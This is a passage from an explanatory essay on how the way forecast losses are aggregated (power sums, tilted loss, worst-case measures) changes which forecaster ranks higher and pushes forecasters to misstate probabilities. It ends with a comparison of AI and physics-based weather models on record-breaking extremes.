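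An advantage of the quasi-sum is that a day on which two forecasters have the same loss can't affect which of them ranks higher, because it adds the same amount to both sums. This isn't true of the largest single loss. If A and B both misjudge an eleventh day by 20 degrees, they both have a largest loss of 20, so they tie even if one of them did better on the other ten days.

### Five ways to score the same ten days

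The table applies five kinds of aggregation to the two records. Only the numbers within a row are comparable.

| Aggregation | Formula | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | x₁ + … + xₙ | 30 | 24 | B |
| Power sum, k = 1.2 | (x₁ᵏ + … + xₙᵏ)^(1/k) | 20.4 | 19.3 | B |
| Power sum, k = 1.5 | the same | 13.9 | 16.5 | A |
| Tilted loss, t = 0.01 | (1/t) ln[(e^(tx₁) + … + e^(txₙ))/n] | 3.0 | 2.5 | B |
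| Tilted loss, t = 0.1 | the same | 3.0 | 3.7 | A |
| Average of the worst 20% | average of the largest 0.2n losses | 3 | 8 | A |
| Single worst loss | max(x₁, …, xₙ) | 3 | 15 | A |

With the plain sum, only the total loss matters, so thirty errors of 1 degree count the same as one error of 30 degrees. Its defenders consider this an advantage because no single unusual day gets extra weight.

Power sums with k above 1 give more weight to large losses, and the choice of k determines how much more. For these two records, B is better when k is below 1.27 and A is better when k is above it. The main argument for power sums is that they are the only quasi-sums that don't depend on the unit of measurement. Their drawback is that they distinguish less between good and excellent forecasts as k rises. At k = 10, B's total would stay at 15 to many decimal places even if its forecasts on all nine of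 its good days were perfect.

#### Exponential weighting

The exponential generator is u(x) = e^(tx) − 1, where t sets the strength of the weighting. In *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021) use it in the form shown in the table and call the result the tilted loss. Mathematicians who study financial risk call it entropic risk. The tilted loss averages the exponentials instead of adding them, so it isn't strictly a quasi-sum, but it ranks records of equal length the same way as the quasi-sum with this generator.

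Li and colleagues recommend the tilted loss because it covers the whole range from the average loss, as t approaches 0, to the single worst loss, as t grows without limit. For small t, it is close to the average plus t/2 times the variance of the losses. B has an average loss of 2.4 and a variance of 17.64, so at t = 0.01 this approximation gives 2.4 + 0.005 × 17.64 = 2.49, which matches the exact value to two decimal places. A's losses are all equal, so its variance is zero and its tilted loss is 3 for every t.

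The tilted loss also has an interpretation for people who doubt that their record represents the future. An imaginary opponent can change how often each of the ten days occurs to make the forecaster look as bad as possible, but incurs a penalty for moving away from equal frequencies. The tilted loss is the highest value of average loss minus penalty that the opponent can achieve.

At t = 0.1, the opponent's best choice is to make B's bad day occur 31% of the time instead of 10%. That raises B's average loss to 5.35. Subtracting the penalty of 1.68 leaves 3.67, shown as 3.7 in the table. Someone who thinks disasters may become more common than in the record has a reason to use this rule.

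With a large t, however, the worst day gets almost all the weight. At t = 1, B's tenth day gets more than 99.99% of it. A negative t gives large losses less weight than small ones, which is the opposite of what a warning service wants. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, study negative values as a way to protect a model from noisy outliers in its training data.

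#### The worst few per cent

Another approach is to look only at the tail of the record. The simplest version is value at risk, the smallest number that losses exceed on no more than a chosen share of days. If that share is one day in ten, A's value at risk is 3 degrees and B's is only 1. B's would still be 1 if its error on the tenth day had been 150 degrees instead of 15, because value at risk marks where the tail begins and doesn't measure the size of the losses within it.

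Conditional value at risk fixes this by averaging the losses in the tail. Over the worst two days of ten, B's average is (15 + 1)/2 = 8, against 3 for A. This average is easy to interpret for someone who plans for bad days, and it doesn't depend on units. But the result depends on how many days we count as the tail. A is better if we average over the worst six days or fewer, the two are equal at seven, and B is better at eight or more.

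Days outside the tail don't affect conditional value at risk, so it fails strict monotonicity. It isn't associative either, and it can be unreliable when there are few data. The worst 1% of a year is between three and four days, so one unusual storm can determine the result.

#### The single worst loss

Using only the single worst loss takes this further, since the score then depends on one day. This rule is continuous and associative but not strictly monotonic, because B's score stays at 15 however the errors on its other nine days change, as long as none exceeds 15. *Thinking Inside the Ball* (2021) describes minimising the worst case as the basic paradigm of robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must hold up under the least favourable conditions.

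Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, argue for minimizing the largest error because rare cases matter. If fog is rare, a forecaster can be wrong every time there is fog and still have a low average error, but the largest error will be high. Their own example is a face detector trained on typical pictures, which may mistake a watermelon for a face because both are elliptical.

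They tested the idea by training a neural network to detect faces, concentrating on the pictures it was still getting wrong. The network misclassified 0.14% of new pictures. Ordinary training for low average loss produced a network that misclassified 0.35%, even after about 500 times as many passes through the data. However, the researchers had first removed every picture that an earlier network had labelled wrongly, so the data contained no hopeless cases.

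Real records contain outliers, and Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler acknowledge that a single one can make the result of minimising the worst loss meaningless. They suggest letting the method set aside a limited number of cases as outliers, which is sensible if the outliers are mislabelled pictures. In a weather record, the largest error might come from a broken thermometer or from the disaster the service most needed to forecast, and a rule that discards the largest losses would remove it in either case. Someone has to check the observation before deciding whether to keep it.

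### The exponential rule depends on units

The tilted loss prefers A at t = 0.1 and B at t = 0.01. We can confirm this by adding up the values of e^(tx) − 1 for each record:

| | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.1 | 10 × 0.350 = 3.50 | 9 × 0.105 + 3.482 = 4.43 | A |
| t = 0.01 | 10 × 0.0305 = 0.305 | 9 × 0.0101 + 0.162 = 0.252 | B |

This makes the unit of measurement important. Suppose one office records errors in degrees and uses t = 0.01, so it prefers B. A second office uses the same formula and the same t but records errors in tenths of a degree, so A's errors become 30 and B's worst error becomes 150. Because the formula only uses the product of t and x, this has the same effect as using t = 0.1 with degrees, and the second office prefers A even though the forecasts and the weather are the same.

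Changing the unit from Celsius to Fahrenheit can reverse the ranking of A and B, because an error of 1 degree Celsius is an error of 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit. With t = 0.05, B is better in Celsius and A is better in Fahrenheit.

The solution is to give t a unit, such as 0.05 per degree Celsius, and to convert it along with the data. In Fahrenheit it becomes 0.05/1.8, or about 0.028, and the conclusion stays the same. The unit also helps in choosing t, because 1/t is a size of error, here 20 degrees Celsius. For errors much smaller than that, the rule behaves almost like the plain sum, and for errors much larger, the weight grows very rapidly. If harm starts to climb steeply at a particular size of error, a rule with a built-in scale may describe it better than a power.

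Power sums avoid the problem of units, but the same exponent can affect different losses very differently. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues warn that comparing aggregations only makes sense once we have fixed the loss. Suppose one forecaster gave a 10% chance of a storm that then came, and another gave 1%. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.98, and squaring them makes the worse forecast count about one and a half times as much as the other. Their log losses are 2.30 and 4.61, and squaring those makes it count four times as much.

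### Choosing an aggregation is also choosing a loss

To rank two records with a quasi-sum, we compare u⁻¹ of one sum of u(xᵢ) with u⁻¹ of the other. Because u⁻¹ is increasing, it doesn't change which is larger, so a quasi-sum of the original losses ranks records exactly as a plain sum of the transformed losses does. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues call the choice between these descriptions a matter of perspective.

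Using the size of each error as the loss and combining the losses with an exponent of k = 2 gives the same ranking as using the squared error as the loss and adding up the losses. The effect of an exponent therefore depends on which loss it applies to. If a program already reports squared errors and an analyst applies k = 2 to them, the errors end up raised to the fourth power, and an error of 15 degrees counts as much as 50,625 errors of 1 degree.

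The choice between the Brier score and the log loss is also a choice of this kind. If x is the log loss, e^(−x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The function

u(x) = (1 − e^(−x))²

therefore turns the log loss into the Brier score. For the 10% forecast of a storm that came, it gives (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, as it should. This function is convex only for forecasts that gave more than 50% to what happened. For worse forecasts it is concave, and it levels off at 1. This is why the Brier score gives the worst forecasts less weight than the log loss does.

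If we know how harm depends on the size of the error, we can use that curve as u. Otherwise, u has to represent a preference. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues interpret u(x) as negative utility, meaning how dissatisfied someone is with a loss of x.

To see the effect of u, we can find the constant daily error that would be as bad as B's record. Under the plain sum, it is B's average error, 2.4 degrees. For someone whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the error, it is B's root mean square error, 4.8 degrees. This person would accept a constant error of up to twice B's average to avoid B's occasional very large errors.

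Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues caution against confusing the axioms for aggregation with those of utility theory. The utility axioms, which von Neumann and Morgenstern made famous, concern how a rational person chooses between gambles. Showing that a rule is a quasi-sum doesn't show that a rational person ought to use it.

### Setting the strength of the weighting

Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues don't provide a method for choosing the exponent, but they suggest that some uses might call for a participatory, democratic choice of aggregation. For power sums, one question is enough to get a value. Pick a small error a and a large error b, and ask the people who bear the consequences how many small errors they would accept to avoid one large one. If they are indifferent at m small errors, then

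m × aᵏ = bᵏ

and taking logarithms gives

k = ln m / ln(b/a)

Suppose a weather service sends temperature forecasts to hospitals, and asks the hospital managers to compare errors of 2 degrees with errors of 10 degrees. If they would accept exactly five small errors to avoid one large one, k is 1 and the plain sum is right for them, because five errors of 2 degrees add up to 10. If they would accept 25, k is 2. The managers discuss it and settle on 15. Then

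k = ln 15 / ln 5 = 2.71 / 1.61 = 1.68

The losses, each raised to this power, sum to 64 for forecaster A and 104 for forecaster B, so the service should choose A.

This assumes that a power function describes the managers' preferences, and a second question can test that assumption. With k = 1.68, one error of 20 degrees should be as bad as about 3.2 (2^1.68) errors of 10 degrees. An exponential generator that fits their first answer equally well has t = 0.23 per degree, and it makes the 20-degree error as bad as 10.6 errors of 10 degrees. Both rules fit the answer to the first question, but they differ by a factor of three on an error twice as large. The questions should therefore include the largest plausible error. If the answers fit neither rule, the service can draw a curve for u through them.

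Some managers may say that no number of 2-degree errors would be as bad as one 10-degree error. No value of k can represent this, because in any power sum enough small errors outweigh a large one. These managers may mean that 2-degree errors do no harm. In that case the service should change the loss, for instance by counting only the degrees beyond 2, and then ask the managers about errors that do matter to them.

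Nobody can answer such questions precisely, and another group of managers might have said 10 or 25, which would make k 1.43 or 2. Working backwards from the decision often helps. The preference between A and B switches at k = 1.27, and 5^1.27 is a little under 8. The managers therefore don't need to agree on an exact number, since everyone who would accept at least eight 2-degree errors to avoid one 10-degree error should prefer A.

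## What heavier weighting does to stated probabilities

The hospital managers picked an exponent for errors in degrees. When the forecast is a probability instead of a temperature, a convex generator lets forecasters lower their expected total by stating a probability they don't believe.

Suppose a storm has a 1% chance on each of 1,000 days, and storms come on 10 of them. One forecaster says 1% every day and another says 18%.

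| | Says 1% | Says 18% | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the Brier scores | 9.9 | 38.8 | 1% |
| Sum of the squared Brier scores | 9.6 | 5.6 | 18% |

Over 990 quiet days and ten stormy ones, a forecaster who always says 1% is perfectly calibrated, while one who always says 18% overstates the risk eighteenfold. The Brier score favors the first forecaster, but squaring each day's score before adding reverses the ranking. Saying 18% instead of 1% cuts the squared score from 0.96 to 0.45 on each stormy day and adds only about 0.001 on each quiet day, so the total increase over the quiet days is smaller than the total reduction over the stormy ones.

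Squaring the Brier score makes it no longer proper. Gneiting and Raftery call propriety essential for evaluating forecasts in research and daily operations.

### The best probability to state

Let p be the probability that a forecaster believes and q the one she states. Her loss is the k-th power of the gap between q and the outcome, which is 1 if the storm comes and 0 if it doesn't. With k = 2 this is the Brier score, and with k = 4 it is the squared Brier score. Her expected loss is

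p(1 − q)ᵏ + (1 − p)qᵏ

If k is greater than 1, this has a single lowest point. There, raising q slightly saves as much on average from storms as it costs on quiet days:

p(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − p)qᵏ⁻¹

Rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(k−1))

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of the storm, so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. The best odds to state are a power of the odds she believes, and the two match at every p only when k = 2. When k = 4, the best odds to state are the cube root of the odds she believes. The cube root of 99 is about 4.63, so if she believes the odds are 1 to 99, the best odds to state are 1 to 4.63, or a chance of about 18%.

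The table shows the best probability to state for each of several beliefs. The last column uses the square of the log loss, which needs a different formula.

| Belief | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 10 | Squared log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 18% | 38% | 13% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 10% | 25% | 32% | 44% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 90% | 75% | 68% | 56% | 71% |
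| 99% | 99.99% | 99% | 91% | 82% | 62% | 87% |

When the exponent k is 1 or less, the forecaster minimizes her expected loss by stating 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to her belief. The plain distance between forecast and outcome, where k is 1, is therefore unsuitable as a loss for probabilities, because it doesn't reward her for stating the probability she believes.

#### Why every convex generator has this effect

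Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, derive a condition that covers other scores and other generators. It applies to smooth, strictly proper scores that treat the event and its absence alike. They write it for rewards, but it is easy to restate for losses. Let L₁ be the forecaster's loss if the storm comes and L₀ her loss if it doesn't, given what she has stated. The best q then satisfies

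q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × u′(L₁)/u′(L₀)

Here u′(x) is the slope of the generator at x, meaning how much the weighted loss grows with one further unit of loss.

If a forecaster thinks a storm is unlikely, a storm would give her the larger loss. A convex generator is steeper at larger losses, so the ratio of the slope at the storm loss to the slope at the no-storm loss is above 1, and she states higher odds of a storm than she believes. If she thinks a storm is likely, the ratio is below 1 and she states lower odds. The slopes are equal only when the two losses are equal, which happens at 50%. A generator that curves upwards everywhere therefore makes any proper score of this kind improper. Only a forecaster who believes the probability is 0%, 50% or 100% has no reason to state a different one.

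(The function that turns the log loss into the Brier score is a generator too, and both scores are proper. It escapes because it is convex for small losses and concave for large ones, in such a way that its slopes at L₁ and L₀ are the same for every q.)

For the squared log loss, u′(x) = 2x, so the stated odds are the believed odds multiplied by ln q/ln(1 − q). We have to solve this numerically for q, and a believed probability of 1% gives a stated probability of about 13%.

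Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that, for the exponential generator with the log loss and a weighting of strength t, the stated odds are the believed odds raised to the power 1/(1 + t). Raising the gap to the power k = t + 2 produces the same distortion. At t = 2, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% should again say 18%, while at t = 0.1 she should say 1.5%.

These results assume that the forecaster wants to minimise the expected value of u(loss), which is accurate for someone who will make many forecasts. A quasi-sum also applies u⁻¹ to the total. With a single forecast, u⁻¹ undoes u, so a forecaster who minimises her expected total should be honest. Over hundreds of forecasts, the total becomes predictable, and she minimises it by minimising the average of u(loss), so she again has an incentive to shade her stated probabilities.

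### Unlikely disasters and near-certain ones

Weighting large errors more heavily raises the stated probability of unlikely disasters and lowers that of almost certain ones. With k = 4, a forecaster who thinks a flood has a 1% chance should say 18%. People who want catastrophes to count for more might welcome that, since it errs on the side of caution, but the table is symmetrical, so a forecaster who is 99% sure of a flood should say 82%.

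In both cases she is guarding against the larger of her two possible losses. When a flood is nearly certain, her worst possible result is a dry day after a forecast of 99%. The generator treats that loss the same as the loss from a flood after a forecast of 1%, because its weighting depends only on the size of the loss.

This matters to anyone who acts on the stated probability. With k = 4, the forecaster says 10% when she believes the chance of a storm is about 0.14%, or 1 in 730, and the port that closes at a stated 10% then closes for that small a risk. A town that evacuates at a stated 90% doesn't act until she is 99.86% sure. The port could compensate by closing at 32%, but it is simpler for the forecaster to state the probability she believes and for each user to choose a threshold that suits their costs.

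Giving extra weight to misses, as opposed to large errors, distorts the probability in a different way. If the Brier score counts c times as much when the storm comes, the best forecast satisfies

q/(1 − q) = c × p/(1 − p)

The odds go up by the same factor whatever the belief, so the forecaster overstates likely and unlikely storms alike.

| Belief | Misses weighted 4 times | Large errors weighted, k = 3 |
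|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 19% |
| 95% | 99% | 81% |

The two methods look almost the same for an unlikely storm. For a likely one, the extra weight on misses would help a service avoid missed warnings, but the convex generator would increase the risk of them.

#### More than two possible outcomes

Shading can change which of two days looks more dangerous, but only when there are three or more possible outcomes. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that in that case a forecaster who shades compresses her probabilities, so that the ratio between any two of them moves closer to 1.

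With the log loss and an exponential generator at t = 1, the best probabilities to state are proportional to the square roots of the believed ones. A forecaster who believes there is a 65% chance of a dry day, 30% of light rain and 5% of a flood should state 51%, 35% and 14%. The probability of light rain rises past the equal share of one third, so the probabilities don't all simply move towards an equal share.

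Suppose that only a storm does harm. On Saturday the forecaster considers calm, breezy and stormy weather equally likely. On Sunday she thinks there is a 68% chance of calm, a 32% chance of a storm and no chance of breezy weather. A storm is slightly less likely on Sunday, but she should state a 33% chance of a storm for Saturday and 41% for Sunday. A festival organiser who relied on these numbers would choose Saturday, the riskier day. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that, under mild conditions on the score, such reversals exist for every generator that curves upwards.

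The forecaster's stated probability also depends on how we ask the question. She gives the storm a 33% chance if we ask about Saturday's three kinds of weather together, but 41% if we ask only whether there will be a storm.

### Forecasts of a single number

Suppose there is a 10% chance of 100 mm of rain tomorrow and a 90% chance of none, and a forecaster must name one amount. If her loss is the k-th power of the error in millimetres, k determines which feature of the distribution she should report.

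With k = 1, the best forecast is the median. Raising the forecast by 1 mm adds 1 mm to the error if the rainfall turns out lower and removes 1 mm if it turns out higher, so the expected error is smallest when the two are equally likely. Here there is a 90% chance of a dry day, so the median is zero.

With k = 2, the best forecast is the mean, 0.1 × 100 = 10 mm, because expected squared error is smallest where the probability-weighted errors above and below the forecast are equal. As k grows very large, the best forecast approaches the midpoint of the range, which minimizes the largest possible error, however unlikely the far end is.

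The formula for probabilities still works for powers in between, because the rainfall can take only two values and we can measure it in units of 100 mm. The table also gives the forecasts for the opposite case, a 90% chance of 100 mm.

| Power | Forecast if 100 mm has a 10% chance | Average error | Largest possible error | Forecast if 100 mm has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0 mm | 10 mm | 100 mm | 100 mm |
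| k = 2 | 10 mm | 18 mm | 90 mm | 90 mm |
| k = 4 | 32 mm | 36 mm | 68 mm | 68 mm |
| Very large | 50 mm | 50 mm | 50 mm | 50 mm |

Raising k from 1 to 4 reduces the largest possible error by about a third but more than triples the average error. Neither 32 mm nor 50 mm of rain is a possible outcome. When heavy rain is likely, k = 4 lowers the forecast from 100 mm to 68 mm, which is a poor forecast to give a flood service.

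Someone mainly worried about forecasting too little rain can use a lopsided loss instead. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, describe this with the "newsboy problem", in which a seller must order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. If each unit of shortfall costs more than each unit of excess, the best order is a high quantile of demand, a number that demand is unlikely to exceed. In the rain example, if each millimetre of underforecast is penalised more than nine times as heavily as each millimetre of overforecast, the best forecast is 100 mm. No convex loss that treats underforecasts and overforecasts alike would produce that answer, because its best forecast never goes past the midpoint when heavy rain is the less likely outcome.

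The distortion remains when the forecaster states a whole distribution. A common loss for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists among the strictly proper rules. For each possible amount of rain, we compare the stated probability that no more than this amount will fall with 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score adds up the squared differences over all amounts. If the forecaster allows only for 0 mm and 100 mm, the score equals 100 times the Brier score. Squaring the score therefore leads her to state a 32% chance of 100 mm when she believes the chance is 10%.

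### Forecasters with their own attitude to risk

So far, the evaluator has chosen the generator, but a forecaster's own preferences can have the same effect. If a meteorologist's bonus depends on her Brier score and she dislikes a very bad score more than she enjoys several good ones, she will behave as if the evaluator had applied a convex generator to her score.

According to Bickel, Winkler and Murphy (1970) took a quadratic score for an event with two outcomes and gave the forecaster a quadratic or exponential utility function. A forecaster who avoids risk then moves her stated probabilities towards 50%, and one who seeks risk moves them towards 0% or 100%. Seeking risk is more worrying for disasters. The k = 1.5 column in the first table of probabilities corresponds to a concave generator on the Brier score. In that column, a forecaster who believes a storm has a 10% chance states 1.2%.

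The shading can be large. Bickel reports that Murphy and Winkler calculated in 1971 that a forecaster with a quadratic utility who believes the chance of an event is 90% does best to state about 64%, which is 25.93 percentage points lower.

Bickel finds, however, that in many situations the best forecast is close to the honest one, and that with exponential utility the logarithmic score is the least affected of the three main proper scores. The size of the effect depends on how strong the attitude is. At t = 0.1 with the log loss, a forecaster who believes the probability is 90% states 88%, a difference few users would notice. But when she believes it is 1%, she states 1.5%, which makes a rare disaster look one and a half times as likely. I wouldn't call that minor for a service that plans around rare disasters.

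Smaller payments may help, depending on the forecaster's utility function. In Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller's formula for exponential utility and the logarithmic score, only the product of the forecaster's risk aversion and the size of the payments matters. Cutting the payments to a tenth therefore has the same effect as hiring someone with a tenth of the risk aversion. But if her utility is a power function, changing the scale of the payments makes no difference.

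#### Overstated chances of rain

Bickel and Kim found that The Weather Channel, a commercial forecaster in the United States, overstated small chances of rain. We would expect this from forecasters who weight large errors more heavily, but also from forecasters who care more about misses than about false alarms. If viewers complain more often about getting soaked than about carrying an umbrella on a dry day, a broadcaster has a commercial reason to raise every probability of rain.

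Forecasts of very likely rain would help distinguish the two explanations. A forecaster who avoids large errors of any kind should understate a 95% chance, while one who wants to avoid unexpected rain should overstate it. A bias at low probabilities can't by itself show that the forecasters were averse to risk in Winkler and Murphy's sense.

#### Shading that hides overconfidence

Shading can also make a poor forecaster look better. A badly overconfident forecaster might believe the chance of a storm is 0.14% on days when it is really 10%. With k = 4 she would state 10%, so her forecasts for those days would appear well calibrated.

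Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller suggest that something similar may have happened in economic experiments. Palfrey and Wang asked people to predict other players' moves in a game, and argued that the predictions were better calibrated under proper scores than under a linear one. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller reply that the participants may really have overreacted to recent moves, and that risk aversion may have hidden part of the overreaction. They base this only on theory and present it as a reason to interpret such data carefully.

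### Recovering the honest probability

If we know the generator, we can undo the distortion. For powers of the gap, we solve the formula for p instead of q:

p/(1 − p) = (q/(1 − q))ᵏ⁻¹

With k = 4, we cube the stated odds. A forecast of 17.8% has odds of 0.216, and cubing them gives odds of 0.0101, or a probability of 1%.

Another method, which Bickel credits to a 1969 paper by Winkler, changes the score so that the forecaster has no reason to shade her forecast. If her dissatisfaction with a penalty of x is u(x), we set the penalty to u⁻¹ of a proper loss, so that her dissatisfaction equals the proper loss. For example, if her dissatisfaction is the square of the penalty, the penalty should be the distance between her forecast and the outcome, because squaring that distance gives the Brier score. A forecaster with no aversion to risk would respond to the same penalty by saying 0% or 100%.

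This second method is suitable when the aversion is the forecaster's own. It does not help an evaluator who deliberately chose a convex generator, because applying u⁻¹ to the losses first would return the plain sum. That evaluator has to convert the stated probabilities instead.

The focal loss, used in machine learning, multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the model gives more probability to the right answer, so training concentrates on the cases the model gets wrong. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues show that a common version of it is the log loss with a particular generator. In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) prove that the focal loss isn't strictly proper, and that its best prediction is underconfident whenever the most likely answer has a probability above 50% but below 100%. With the common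 setting and only two possible answers, a model that minimised this loss perfectly would state a 1% risk as about 15%. They also prove that a formula recovers the true probability from the model's output, and that applying it never changes which answer is ranked most likely.

Real models don't minimise their loss perfectly. Charoenphakdee and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which training with the focal loss produced reliable probabilities. They explain that deep neural networks are often overconfident, and the blunting can offset this. Applying the formula would then make the probabilities worse.

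#### What can go wrong with the correction

For rare events, a small change in the stated probability makes a large difference to the probability recovered from it. With k = 4, a stated 15% converts to 0.5% and a stated 20% to 1.5%. If a forecaster rounds to the nearest 5%, a stated 15% could mean a risk anywhere from 1 in 340 to 1 in 110. Using the wrong exponent causes a larger error. If we assume k = 3 when the forecaster was responding to k = 4, we convert a stated 17.8% to 4.5% instead of 1%.

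An evaluator who chose the generator knows k, but a forecaster's own aversion to risk is much harder to measure. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller point out that measurements of it are always noisy and that it can even change with a person's mood. They discuss paying forecasters in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so that a better score gives a higher chance of winning. In theory this removes the problem, because a person who maximises expected utility values each extra percentage point of that chance equally. Experiments have given mixed results. The logarithmic score also can't be converted into tickets unless forecasters agree to avoid extreme probabilities, because its penalties have no limit.

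They also propose a correction for groups. If we know how risk aversion varies in the population, but not how averse each forecaster is, we can calculate the belief each forecast would imply at every possible level of aversion and average the results. With enough independent forecasters, the group's average approaches their true average belief, if they all shade their forecasts as the theory predicts. In *Dual Scoring*, Chambers, Healy and Lambert construct a score that requires less information. It keeps every misstatement within a fixed bound as long as nobody's risk aversion exceeds a known level.

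Some people don't follow expected utility, and then the formula may have no inverse. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, consider a quadratic score that pays 1 − (1 − q)² if it rains and 1 − q² if it doesn't. Saying 50% guarantees a payment of 0.75. People who are pessimistic about any gamble may take that guarantee for a range of beliefs around 50%, and no formula can then recover which of those beliefs they held. Kothiyal and colleagues note that a large share of the probabilities people state in experiments is exactly 50%, though this bunching wasn't prominent in an earlier experiment that tested a correction of this kind. They remove the guaranteed payment at 50% by designing the payments so that the same outcome always pays more, whatever the forecaster says.

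### When the output is an action

A distorted probability is a fault because people read it as an estimate of how often something happens. If the output is an action instead, it contains no such estimate to distort.

Suppose a town must decide today how much pumping capacity to rent for tomorrow, when there is a 10% chance of 100 mm of rain and a 90% chance of none. Too little capacity leads to flooding, and too much wastes money. If the harm grows with the fourth power of the gap between capacity and rainfall, in either direction, the town should rent enough for 32 mm rather than for the mean of 10 mm. It should still not tell residents to expect 32 mm.

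Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues defend their method by arguing that changing the generator changes the objective, so it is a conceptual mistake to ask which generator gives better predictions for a given problem. I think this is right when one organisation both makes the forecast and bears the consequences. But the forecasts in their weather experiment are probabilities for four kinds of weather, scored with the log loss, and anyone who wants to use such forecasts as frequencies has to check their calibration first.

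A public forecast also has many users. The port closes at 10% and the town evacuates at 90%, and each can act sensibly on an honest probability. If a forecaster shades her probabilities to suit a particular generator, she partly makes their decisions for them, using a loss function that neither chose.

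## Training a model to take extremes seriously

Training adjusts a machine-learned weather model to the way its forecasts are scored, much as a forecaster who wants a low score adjusts her own forecasts. The model is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, and a training program changes them step by step to minimize the average loss over years of past weather. Many developers have used squared error as that loss, which leads the model to forecast the mean of the possible outcomes.

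### Why squared error blunts extremes

Suppose a storm will drop 100 mm of rain on one of five neighbouring towns tomorrow and none on the other four, and nothing in the data shows which town it will hit. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 20 mm for every town. No town will get 20 mm, and a flood service that acts when the forecast reaches 50 mm will not act.

A physics-based model instead starts from an estimate of the current weather and calculates one possible future from the equations of motion, so it puts the full 100 mm on one town. It picks the right town one time in five. Its expected squared error over the five towns is 16,000, twice the 8,000 of the flat forecast, but it forecasts floods about as often as they happen.

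Over a long record, forecasting the mean makes extremes too rare. If X is the mean forecast and Y the outcome, then

variance of Y = variance of X + average variance of Y around X

so the forecasts vary less than the weather whenever some uncertainty remains. Suppose daily temperatures vary around the seasonal normal with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the best possible forecast has errors with a standard deviation of 3. The forecasts then have a standard deviation of √(25 − 9) = 4 degrees. If both follow a bell curve, the temperature is at least 10 degrees above normal on 2.3% of days, but the forecast is that high on only 0.6%. Even a perfect forecast of the mean would therefore predict such heat about a quarter as often as it occurs.

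The shortfall also grows with the size of the event. In this example, the forecast averages 6.4 degrees above normal on days that turn out 10 above, a shortfall of 3.6 degrees. On days that turn out 15 above, it averages 9.6, a shortfall of 5.4.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* that all models that learn from data underestimate record-breaking events, by an amount that grows linearly with the margin by which the record is broken. They report this pattern in ten AI models. They deliberately left out physics-based models, and a perfect forecast of the mean would show a linear shortfall too, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that a model learned badly. They also cite an experiment by Subich and others, who changed only the loss function of the AI model GraphCast and found that the finest detail it could represent went from 1,250 km to 160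 km.

### How AI models do on record-breaking weather

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It used forecasts from 708 start times in 2022, for one to ten days ahead, over all land except the Antarctic. It counted a value as a record if it was beyond anything in the 1979–2017 data for that place and month.

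| Model | Heat records missed | Cold records missed | Wind records missed | Forecasts of record heat that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 49% | 62% | 65% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 70% | 91% | 50% |
| Aurora | 73% | 65% | 90% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 94% | 96% | 50% |

HRES missed the fewest records of every kind. It also forecast about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, while Aurora forecast only 0.4 times as many. We would expect this pattern if the AI models forecast something close to the mean. Biegert and colleagues found that the models' ranking changed with the score used, because scores treat misses and false alarms differently. They also describe a 2026 study in which Zhang and others looked only at cases where a record was broken and concluded that physics-based models were better.

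Other results favour the AI models. An earlier paper by Biegert and others, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), applied a statistical correction to each model's forecasts to measure how much information they contained. GraphCast then beat HRES for every variable, record type and lead time considered. With the same kind of correction, the results of the October comparison were more mixed. GraphCast and Aurora were ahead for cold records at medium and long lead times, and the models differed little for wind.

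The clearest evidence that AI models can handle extremes comes from models that forecast probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of heat over land in 2022 using ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2, an AI model. WeatherNext2's Brier score for the occurrence of records three days ahead was 24% better than that of the ECMWF ensemble.

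The AI models in this study didn't have to forecast a single mean. According to the study, earlier comparisons confused the type of forecast with its quality because they compared an estimate of the mean with a single physical run. I find this persuasive for heat, though the study covers one variable and one year. A simple statistical adjustment to the physics-based ensemble also cut the share of records that exceeded every member's forecast to 9–16%, which fixed most of the ensemble's weakness on that measure, but the adjusted ensemble then forecast too many records.

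### Giving severe outcomes more weight

The most direct remedy is to multiply each squared error by a weight w(y) that is larger when the outcome y is severe. The best forecast is then a weighted mean:

best forecast = average of w(y) × y / average of w(y)

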